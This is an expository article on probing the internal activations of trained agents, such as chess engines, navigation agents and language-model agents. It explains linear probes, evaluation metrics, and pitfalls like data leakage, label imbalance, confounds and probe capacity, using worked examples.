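# Probing trained agents for internal representations: validity and pitfalls

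## What a probe is and what it can be asked about an agent

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some variable from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers hold the trained network fixed, record the numbers it computes as it runs, and fit the probe to predict something they already know about the situation, such as where a piece stands, whether a door is open, or which move comes next. If the predictions are accurate on new data, the network's internal activity carries information about that variable in a form the probe can use. The method developed in neuroscience and in research on image and language networks. Its use on agents, systems that act over many steps, is more recent.

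One reason to look inside an agent is that its behaviour often fits several explanations. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) gives the example of a simulated forager moving towards food. The forager might be following a planned route, choosing each step from memory as it goes, or applying a simple rule, and its path could look the same in all three cases.

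### The agent and its activations

Most agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable when they lead to reward. Others are language models that receive a text description of their situation and write the next action. Both kinds are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list. Training adjusts the weights, which are fixed afterwards. The lists are called activations, and they change with the input.

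AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a well-documented case. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) describes a network that takes in the board as an 8 × 8 grid with 119 numbers per square and passes it through 20 layers. Each layer produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. The network has two output parts, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head gives the expected result of the game. During play, AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations, but McGrath and colleagues left this search out of their analysis.

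A chess position shows nearly everything that matters. Many agents see only a fragment of their surroundings and need a memory, which a recurrent network supplies by carrying some of its activations over from one step to the next. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in unfamiliar houses without any vision. At each step the agent receives an observation *o* of seven numbers: the goal's coordinates, its own coordinates and its heading. Its memory consists of two lists, *h* and *c*, which a standard recurrent component called an LSTM updates:

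(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ) = LSTM(*o*ₜ, (*h*ₜ₋₁, *c*ₜ₋₁))

Anything the agent remembers about a wall it hit forty steps ago must be stored in those two lists. Agents with this memory reached the goal in 95% of episodes, while agents without memory almost never did.

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate list of activations for each token at each layer. Researchers must therefore choose which token to probe as well as which layer. They usually choose the last token before the action, because any information that affects the action has to reach that position by the end of the computation.

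### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the standard form. For a variable with several possible values, the probe computes

scores = *W h* + *b*, probabilities = softmax(scores)

where *h* is the list of activations, *W* holds one row of weights for each possible value, and *b* holds one constant for each. Softmax turns scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total.

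Suppose an agent has only two activations, *h* = (2, 1), and the target variable is the corridor the agent is heading for. The following calculation uses made-up weights.

| Corridor | Weights | Constant | Score | *e* to the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.705 |
| Centre | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.259 |
| Right | (−1, 0.5) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.035 |

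The left score, for instance, is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 2. Suppose the agent went to the centre. The probe's loss, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, here −ln 0.259 = 1.35. Fitting reduces that loss in small steps. Each step changes each row of weights by the step size times an error times *h*. The error is 1 minus the predicted probability for the true corridor, and 0 minus the predicted probability for each of the others. With a step size of 0.1, the centre weights go from (0, 1) to about (0.15, 1.07), the other rows and the constants shift likewise, and the probability of "centre" rises from 0.26 to 0.45. A real fit repeats this over thousands of recorded moments. As Alain and Bengio point out, the problem is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

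Training the probe changes only *W* and *b*, while the agent's own weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. If the target is a number, such as a distance, the probe has no softmax and is trained to minimise squared error. A nonlinear probe has its own hidden layers between *h* and the prediction, so it can compute more by itself than a linear probe can.

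A probe with 16,384 weights per class can fit chance patterns in its training examples, so it should be scored on held-out data. McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes for continuous variables on 100,000 chess positions, tuned them on 30,000 others and tested them on a further 30,000. The score may be accuracy. For yes/no variables, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For numbers they report *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always answers with the average. Accuracy can make a probe look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the others. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) therefore uses "recovery", (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority), where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A probe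 that is right 90% of the time on a variable that is "no" 80% of the time has a recovery of 0.5.

A linear probe's score measures how far the network has put a variable into a form that weighted sums can reach, not how much information the layer holds about it. Linear probes often do better on later layers, even though a later layer holds at most the information about the input that an earlier one held. Alain and Bengio explain this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same photograph printed as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone who has to run from the lion.

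### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists probed brains this way long before anyone probed artificial networks. They record many neurons at once and predict from their firing what an animal sees or where it is. Simmons-Edler and colleagues applied these decoding methods more or less directly to their artificial forager.

Alain and Bengio introduced the term "probe" for image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, a linear probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images, while one on the last block they measured misclassified 31%. The error fell at almost every block in between. Language researchers had started using the same idea slightly earlier. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from the vectors that represent words. Studies of translation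 networks and sentence representations followed, and most criticisms of the method and proposed fixes also come from language research.

Researchers then began probing agents. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III and probed their internal states for the answers to 200 yes/no questions about the game. McGrath and colleagues probed for more than a hundred chess concepts, at every layer and at many points in training. By 2026, researchers routinely used probes on language-model agents.

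### What researchers read from agents

Probes most often target the state of the world. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues have no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory detected whether the last action had ended in a collision. It was 98% accurate on held-out data, compared with 50% for guessing, and ten of the 3,072 memory activations were enough for 96%. McGrath and colleagues used probes on AlphaZero to predict whether the opponent threatened mate. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed a language-model agent in a small text-drawn maze with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, probes identified whether it held the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy on held-out states. They located the agent exactly in 35% of cases and within one step in 96%.

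The questions can also be about the past, the future or the agent itself. Some of the 200 questions in the capture-the-flag study were about the past ("Did I see my teammate recently?") and others were about the near future. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a language-model agent needed evidence that had dropped out of its working text. Using 4,096 activations from just before the action, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.549 for predictions based on simple facts such as the length of the text.

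Value, the reward or result an agent can expect from the current point on, is a more abstract target. Once AlphaZero's training was well under way, a linear probe on its tenth layer or later predicted the position scores of another chess engine, Stockfish, with *R*² above 0.75. These scores are not AlphaZero's own estimate of value, which its value head outputs directly. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) probed for a simpler, related target, whether a reward occurs at a given moment in an Atari game. Among several pre-training methods, those that produced activations from which a probe could best predict reward also tended to produce better players.

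Goals are harder to label, because an observer often has to infer them. Artificial tasks avoid this problem by fixing the goal in advance. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a network learned to continue recordings of goal-directed movement in a grid world. The recordings did not include the subgoals, but linear probes could still identify the current one, with accuracy rising from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% from the middle of the network on.

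To test for plans, a probe is trained to predict a future action. Predicting the next action is a weak test, because the network computes that action from the same activations, and by the last layer it must be easy to decode. Predicting later actions is a stronger test. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a simple probe on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on a set of tactical puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues predicted their forager's position 50 to 100 steps ahead, but they used a recurrent decoder, which is much more powerful than a linear probe.

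When several agents interact, a probe may target what another agent is about to do. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes two agents that must take different corridors without seeing each other's assignment. It adapts the approach of Bush and colleagues, who read planned moves from an agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban. A probe on one agent's memory predicted the partner's corridor at chance level at the start, with a macro F1 of 0.344 (a score that weights the three corridors equally), and reached 0.903 five steps later. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) probed language models in games of hidden information to predict an opponent's secret card or strategy. In four of five cases, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers to a direct question.

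### Four claims a good score may support

A high score invites conclusions of very different strength. From the most modest to the most ambitious, they are:

1. The variable is decodable from the agent's activations.
2. Training put it there.
3. The agent uses it.
4. It is the agent's belief, goal or plan.

A claim of decodability requires only a held-out score, a stated kind of probe and a stated baseline to beat. *When Does Reward Teach State?* is careful to claim only that its variable is "linearly recoverable from the policy's features, and nothing more". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) links probing to an older philosophical notion of information, in which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Something can carry information in this sense without using it, as smoke does. Jaderberg and colleagues use stronger language, saying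 that an agent "has knowledge of" a feature when a linear probe predicts it accurately. This is harmless as a definition, but a reader who skips it will conclude much more than the experiment showed. Even the variable's identity is somewhat uncertain because, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, the network may encode something else that correlates with the probed variable.

A probe's success can be credited to training only if the same probe does worse on the raw observation and on an untrained or barely trained copy of the agent. Some variables are in the observation from the start, and layers with random weights let much of the observation through. McGrath and colleagues found that predictions of the Stockfish score were very poor early in training, began to improve markedly after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Sobotka and colleagues found that linear models fitted to the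 raw game information were near chance at predicting an opponent's type. This is good evidence that the language model computes something beyond what it receives, but it doesn't show which part of that is due to training.

Neither comparison involves the agent's actions. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately from the network, and that the probe's score takes no account of what the network goes on to do. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four versions of a system that plans how to push an object. Probes for the state, the action and the goal-directed action scored almost the same across all four, yet success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

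To test whether an agent uses encoded information, researchers change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place correlational and interventional evidence at different levels of a hierarchy. Even a strong correlation between activations and behaviour may arise because both depend on some third factor, and only a deliberate change can distinguish the cases. The Leela work has both kinds of evidence. Besides using a probe, the researchers altered activations one square at a time and found that the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) takes this as a sign that the network actively uses look-ahead information. An agent can also use an encoding that training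 did not create, as when a blind navigator steers by its own coordinates, which are supplied in its observation.

Whether a representation counts as a belief depends partly on what "belief" means. Sobotka and colleagues use the term as game theorists do, for a probability distribution over hidden facts, and say that theirs need not be beliefs in the philosopher's sense. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four stricter criteria, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate, coherent (a claim and its denial do not both come out as true), uniform (it works the same way across subjects), and used by the model. A probe's test score mainly measures accuracy. Representations of goals and plans must meet further requirements, such as persisting over time and influencing later actions.

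The philosopher Harding holds that a system represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not accept this condition, and objects that criteria tied to a particular task make the notion of representation less general. For agents, Harding's condition seems worth keeping at least as a test, since mistakes are the cases in which an agent's picture of the world differs from the world. Suppose an agent walks up to a locked door without the key, the probe's output is "key held", and changing the activations the probe reads makes the agent go back to look for the key. That one episode would be stronger evidence of representation than many episodes in which the probe, the agent and the world all agree.

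## Collecting activations and labels from an agent's behaviour

Each row of a probing dataset holds the agent's activations at one moment and a label, which is the true value of the target variable. In simulated worlds labels are easy to get, because the simulator keeps track of everything, including what the agent cannot see. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built such datasets for 22 Atari games. The console has only 128 bytes of memory, and the researchers used annotated copies of the games' code to find which bytes hold variables such as the ball's position and the room number. They could then label every frame automatically. They fitted their linear probes on 35,000 frames, tuned them on 5,000 and tested them on 10,000.

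An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so two agents playing the same game generate different datasets, as does one agent at two stages of training. Researchers who probe language networks usually avoid this problem because they start from a fixed collection of sentences. Zhang and colleagues counted how often reward occurs in recordings of the same kind of Atari agent early and late in training. The share of rewarded moments rose from 1.5% to 7.5% in Seaquest and from 13.2% to 41.7% in Krull, but fell from 4.2% to 2.9% in Frostbite. Probing for reward would be a different task in each recording, even if the network encoded reward equally well in both.

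### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data are activations recorded while the agent chooses its own actions. In off-policy data, something else chooses the actions, such as a random-number generator or another agent, and the probed network only processes the resulting observations.

Anand and colleagues recorded their games under two players, one that acted randomly and a trained agent whose actions they replaced with random ones 20% of the time for variety. They then probed an untrained network on both sets of recordings. The mean F1, a score that balances missed and false detections, was 0.44 on random play and 0.38 on the trained agent's play. The network had learned nothing and chose no actions, so the difference must come from the states that the player visited. With the trained agent, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.34 in Breakout but rose from 0.48 to 0.61 in Bowling.

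A competent agent often keeps its environment in a few favourable states, which can raise a probe's accuracy. Suppose a hidden counter takes three values. Under random play, each value occurs a third of the time, and a probe on the agent's memory is right 60% of the time. When the agent chooses its own actions, the counter is at zero 70% of the time, and the probe is right 82% of the time. The agent's memory need not be better in the second case. Recovery, introduced earlier, corrects for this by dividing the probe's gain over always guessing the most common value by the largest possible gain. It is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.40 for random play and (0.82 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.40 for the agent's own play. Without the division, the gain falls from 0.27 to 0.12, which would make the agent's memory look worse on its own data.

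Narrow behaviour can also make a probe score poorly. If the agent keeps the counter at zero 98% of the time, the probe sees few examples of other values and may do no better than always predicting zero, even if the agent's memory stores the counter perfectly. The score also becomes very noisy. In a test set of 1,000 moments, five more correct predictions would raise recovery from 0 to 0.25.

Off-policy data restore the variety, but random play may lead the agent into situations it never met in training, where its activations are little guide to how it normally works. If the agent is recurrent, its memory of the episode will also reflect a history it would never have produced itself. It is safest to probe on both on-policy and off-policy data and to treat a large difference between the results as a finding.

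### An agent with a known hidden state

James Allchin's July 2026 study *When Does Reward Teach State?* uses both kinds of data to test whether an agent that learns from reward also learns the hidden state of its task. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each incoming symbol. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether the current choice is its own, and how many steps remain, but never the state. At the end of the episode, it receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 if not.

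In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and "even" is the accepting state. In the mod 3 task, the symbols form a binary number, and the final number must be divisible by three. In both tasks, the agent could work out the state from the symbols it has seen.

Because the rules are known, Allchin can calculate the best achievable success rate exactly, working backwards from the end. Let *V*(*q*, *r*) be the chance of success from state *q* with *r* steps left, and let δ(*q*, *a*) be the state that follows *q* after symbol *a*:

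*V*(*q*, 0) = 1 if *q* is accepting, otherwise 0

*V*(*q*, *r*) = 0.5 × max *V*(δ(*q*, *a*), *r* − 1) + 0.5 × mean *V*(δ(*q*, *a*), *r* − 1)

Both the maximum and the mean run over all symbols *a*. On parity with one step left, the agent can always finish on "even" if it has the choice, and the chance is one half if the environment chooses. So *V* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 from either state, and because both states have the same value, *V* stays at 0.75 for any number of steps. Allchin divides every agent's success rate by the best achievable rate. Random play succeeds half the time on parity, so it scores 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. On mod 3 it scores 0.48.

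The main probe is linear and predicts the state from the agent's activations during its own play. Allchin fitted it on 70% of the episodes and tested it on the other 30%, then did the same with a second linear probe on random play. Allchin also used a control task to check that the probe's accuracy reflected information in the activations rather than the probe's own capacity to learn the task.

A low probe score could mean that the network cannot hold the state. To rule this out, Allchin trained networks of the same design directly on the correct states, using random play. A small recurrent network, a GRU, reached 100% accuracy, even on episodes four times as long as those in training. A transformer without recurrence scored 54% on long parity sequences, about the same as guessing. The results below are for GRU agents, so any missing state is due to how they learned.

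Allchin compared two training methods, A2C and PPO. A2C is a simple method that makes actions more probable when they turn out better than expected. PPO, usually the stronger of the two, reuses each batch of experience several times while limiting how much any one update can change the agent. Allchin ran each method with two ways of crediting actions for the final reward. The "equal" scheme credits every step in full, and the "discounted" scheme credits earlier steps less. The probe gap is accuracy minus majority. Both the probe gap and the success rates are averaged over five training runs.

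| Training | Parity: success | Parity: probe gap | Mod 3: success | Mod 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, equal | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

On parity, A2C agents played no better than chance, and their activations held almost no trace of the state. PPO improved both, with a probe gap of 0.20, though the runs varied a lot (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31). The gaps also stayed well below those of the directly trained networks, which reached 0.46 on parity and 0.60 on mod 3. Five times as much A2C training changed nothing on parity, but on mod 3 it raised success to 0.95 and the probe gap to 0.34, so there the agent had only needed more training.

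Parity is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol leads two different states to the same next state. A 1 swaps even and odd, a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the state depends on every symbol since the start. By contrast, an automaton whose state is just the last symbol needs only a short memory, because each new symbol replaces the previous state.

To test whether this property predicts probe failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. An automaton failed the state probe if average recovery across its five agents was below 0.5. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the 50 others. Moving the threshold to 0.3 or 0.7 changed the counts, but permutation automata still failed more often. A nonlinear probe gave almost the same classification.

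The proposed explanation is that early actions get little credit for the reward. In parity, a single random symbol after an action makes even and odd equally likely again, so the action no longer affects the reward. An action with ten steps to come matters only if the agent controls all ten, and the probability of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Allchin's proof assumes an agent that doesn't yet react to later symbols, so it fits the start of training better than the end.

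The probe on random play shows how much the agents' own behaviour had affected the results. Of the 106 automata that had failed, 102 failed again, and ten that had passed now failed. On a mod 5 counter, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the problem was how unevenly they visited them. Recovery corrects for the most common state, but not for everything else that an agent's habits make predictable. For instance, if an agent tends to choose a 1 in one state and a 0 in another, the probe can use its recent choices to help predict the state.

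### State not encoded, and state encoded but badly used

Reward alone is not enough to distinguish an agent that does not represent the state from one that does but plays badly. Allchin calls the first problem a perception gap and the second a planning gap. In one task, the agent had to finish a sequence with 1000. It achieved only 0.41 of the best possible success, but its probe gap was 0.62, so a probe could read the state. In another task, modelled on the checksum of product barcodes, the agent also did badly, but its probe gap was only 0.03, although a network of the same design could learn the state when trained on it directly. Across nine tasks with clearly suboptimal play, probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

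The distinction is useful because an agent that lacks the state may need more informative observations or a different training signal, while one that has it may need better training in choosing actions. In a preliminary trial with a three-billion-parameter language model, one agent's reward collapsed below that of random play, but a probe could still identify the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with at most 0.20 for guessing. More training on tracking the state would probably not have helped that agent much.

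A planning gap means that the state is decodable but the agent plays poorly. An intervention is needed to tell whether the agent uses the state at all. The study also offers little evidence of agents that earn high reward without the state, because most agents that had not learned it also played badly. Only two of the 106 failing automata had agents with success of 0.85 or more, and the median was 0.48.

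### Neighbouring steps on both sides of the split

Allchin split the data by episode because two consecutive steps of an episode usually have almost the same activations and the same label. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the episode. Anand and colleagues made sure that no test frame also occurred in the training set, but this removes only exact copies, and neighbouring frames may differ by just a few pixels.

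Language research shows how much a probe's score can be inflated when related examples fall on both sides of the train-test split. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests probes that detect false answers to questions about scientists, with several questions per person. A nonlinear probe on a Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.904 with a random split, but only 0.765 when all questions about the same person were kept on one side. A different detection method fell only from 0.917 to 0.908, so a leaky split can also distort a comparison between methods. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) withdrew an earlier result that had a similar leak. A linear probe had seemed to identify which of two replies a person preferred with 84.5% accuracy, but rows derived from the same pair of replies had fallen on both sides of the split, and the corrected figure is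 about 61%.

Leakage can also push a score below chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples came in pairs of near-copies with opposite labels. A probe trained on one member of a pair gave the other the same, wrong label. Its accuracy was 0.244 with a random split and 0.56 when both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the split. The steps just before and after an agent picks up a key form such a pair.

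Each episode should go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. If several episodes share a maze, level or task, and the claim is meant to hold for new ones, the data should be split by maze, level or task instead. The unit used for splitting also determines how much evidence there is. Ten thousand steps from 20 episodes are closer to 20 observations than to 10,000, so error bars should come from resampling episodes.

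In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a language model to write plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. They gave it 166 new problems in each domain, stopped each plan at a random step and appended every conceivable next action in turn, valid or not. A linear probe then predicted from the activations whether the appended action was valid, with an F1 close to 1 from the middle layers on.

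All rows from one plan share the same goal, starting position and earlier actions, and differ only in the last action. The paper describes a random 80/20 split and doesn't mention grouping rows by plan. Without grouping, nearly every plan would appear in both the training and test sets, because each has dozens of rows. The probe could then learn from the training rows that, say, the robot arm is empty in a given plan. The scores stayed high on problems with six to ten blocks, although the model was trained only on problems with three to five. That would answer the objection if the researchers applied the old probes unchanged, but not if they fitted new ones on another random split. The paper doesn't make clear which they did. The finding may well be right, and splitting by plan would be an easy way to check.

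Emami and colleagues also kept only plans in which every action was valid. This removed very few plans in most conditions, but in one condition only 63% of plans were valid, so the probe's data left out the more than one-third of plans in which the model made an invalid move.

### Rare labels

In the same study, invalid actions often made up more than 90% of the labels, because the rules of the game allow few actions at any moment. With five blocks there are 50 actions: five ways to pick up a block, five to put one down, 20 to stack one on another and 20 to unstack. At most five are valid at once, so a probe that always predicts "invalid" is right at least 90% of the time.

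F1 exposes such a probe. For a given class,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the probe labels correctly, averaged over the classes. The table applies these scores to 1,000 made-up actions. The "useful" probe labels 90% of the valid actions and 10% of the invalid ones as valid.

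| Probe and test set | Accuracy | F1, valid class | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "invalid"; 50 of 1,000 valid | 0.95 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Useful probe; 50 of 1,000 valid | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Useful probe; 500 of 1,000 valid | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A useless probe can have higher accuracy than a useful one. Emami and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting F1 for the "valid" class alone, which is stricter here than macro F1 because it leaves out the easy "invalid" class. Anand and colleagues report both accuracy and F1, and always guessing the most common value gave a mean accuracy of 0.24 but an F1 of only 0.14.

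In the last two rows, the probe makes the same kinds of error at the same rates, but its F1 nearly doubles when valid actions become more common. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare between variables with different label frequencies. In the planner study, the probe for whether the arm is empty scored far higher than the one for whether one block is on another. The researchers point out that the first variable is true about half the time, so the difference may come partly from label frequency rather than from what the model represents. Scores for one variable at two stages of training are also hard to compare, because the agent's behaviour affects how often each label occurs.

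Balancing the data is a common remedy, but it changes what the results mean. One way is to discard rows until the classes are equally large. If this includes the test set, the score measures performance on an artificial mix of classes, as in the last row of the table. Another way, which Emami and colleagues used, is to keep all rows but give errors on the rare class more weight during fitting. The test score then still reflects the real mix, but the probe's probabilities do not. If 5% of actions are valid and a balanced probe gives an action a 90% chance of being valid, undoing the balancing means multiplying the odds of 9 to 1 by 5/95, which gives a probability of about 32%. Anyone who uses the probe to raise an alarm during real operation needs this corrected probability.

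Anand and colleagues dropped variables that hardly varied. This prevents trivially high probe scores from inflating the average, but it can also remove variables that a skilled player deliberately holds steady.

### Time, distance and difficulty as stand-ins

Many variables change together over an episode. As a navigating agent approaches its goal, the step count rises, the distance to the goal falls, and the agent becomes more likely to have found the key. A probe for "has the key" may therefore be detecting how far the episode has progressed. Some agents, such as Allchin's, are even given the number of steps remaining.

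*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in language-model agents that repair software. It used recordings of two models that had each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times, and tried to predict from the activations after one, three, five and ten turns whether an attempt would fail. The activations encoded the length of the run so far very well, with *R*² up to 0.98. For one of the models, a predictor that used only three measures of length predicted failure better than the best probe on 2,048 activations at all four points.

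Neither predictor could tell which attempts at a given task would fail. To see how a good overall score can hide this, take an example from the same paper. An agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that ignores the run and gives each attempt its task's failure rate has to rank failures above successes. There are 10 failures and 10 successes, hence 100 pairs. In 81 pairs the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor is right. In one pair it is the other way round. The remaining 18 pairs come from the same task, are ties, and count half. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, from a predictor that knows nothing about the attempts. In general,

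AUROC overall = *w* × AUROC within tasks + (1 − *w*) × AUROC between tasks

where *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task. With 500 tasks, *w* was below 0.001, so the overall score almost entirely reflects which tasks are hard. Within tasks, the probes averaged 0.51 for both models, and the three length measures scored 0.50. For the model in the length comparison, the data were sufficient to rule out a within-task score above roughly 0.55, though not a weak signal below that.

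Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in language models solving mathematics problems. A probe on the first four tokens of an answer predicted success with an AUROC of 0.849 overall but only 0.496 within problems. Bulut also points out that *w* is zero when there is only one attempt per problem, so a high overall score cannot by itself show that the probe detects anything about the attempt. Researchers can still check whether the probe improves on a predictor given only the question. Scoring within problems requires several attempts at each one, so researchers who want these scores need to plan repeated runs from the same starting point before they begin recording.

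One can check whether a probe is relying on elapsed time by fitting a predictor of the label on step count alone, and by scoring the probe only among moments with the same step count. Starting episodes at varied distances from the goal also weakens the correlation between step count and position.

The choice of when to measure activations can leak information about the future. Researchers often compare episodes at a fixed fraction of their length, such as a quarter of the way through, but that point can't be located until the episode is over. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor and found an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, compared with 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the episode. Final episode length alone gave 0.614. Measuring after a fixed number of turns avoids this leak but introduces a different bias, because short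 episodes drop out of the later measurements. The researchers therefore repeated their comparison of early turns using only episodes that lasted at least ten turns, so that every measurement covered the same episodes.

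## How the power of the probe shapes the result

Even with clean data, a probe's score depends on how much the probe itself can compute. A probe with hidden layers may compute a variable that the agent never computed, while a weak probe may miss a variable that the agent stores in a form the probe cannot read.

A made-up example shows both faults. An agent has two activations, *a* and *b*. Activation *a* is 1 if lever A is down and 0 if it is up, and *b* does the same for lever B. A door is open when exactly one lever is down. The nonlinear probe in the table has two hidden units.

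| *a* | *b* | Unit 1: max(0, *a* + *b*) | Unit 2: max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | Unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | shut |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | open |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | open |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | shut |

The nonlinear probe is right every time. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* separates the open cases from the shut ones, so if the four cases are equally common, a fitted linear probe gives "open" a probability of one half for every combination of lever positions. The agent stores only the lever positions, and the nonlinear probe computes the door's state from them, so its perfect score does not show that the agent has worked out whether the door is open. Nor does the linear probe's failure show that the agent lacks the information, since the two lever positions together determine the door's state.

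### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They studied ELMo, a language network that computes a list of activations for each word of a sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 possible labels. The control task uses the same activations and the same 45 labels, but the right answers are random:

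1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one label at random, with the same frequencies as the real labels.
2. Give every occurrence of that word the drawn label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the selectivity.

Each word must have one random label that all its occurrences share. If every occurrence had its own random label, all probes would score at chance on new sentences. With one label per word, a probe can succeed by recognising the word and memorising its label. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

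Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes to probes with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They also used a second task, finding the word on which a given word depends grammatically. In its control task, each word is randomly assigned the same answer every time it appears, either the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The simplest probe for this task was bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations. All figures are percentages or differences between percentages.

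| Probe | Part of speech: real | Control | Selectivity | Dependency: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 points on the control task, so the layer almost entirely improved the probe's ability to memorize. The dependency results are harder to interpret because hidden layers improved accuracy on both tasks. The network may encode some grammar nonlinearly, or the larger probes may have learned more of the task themselves.

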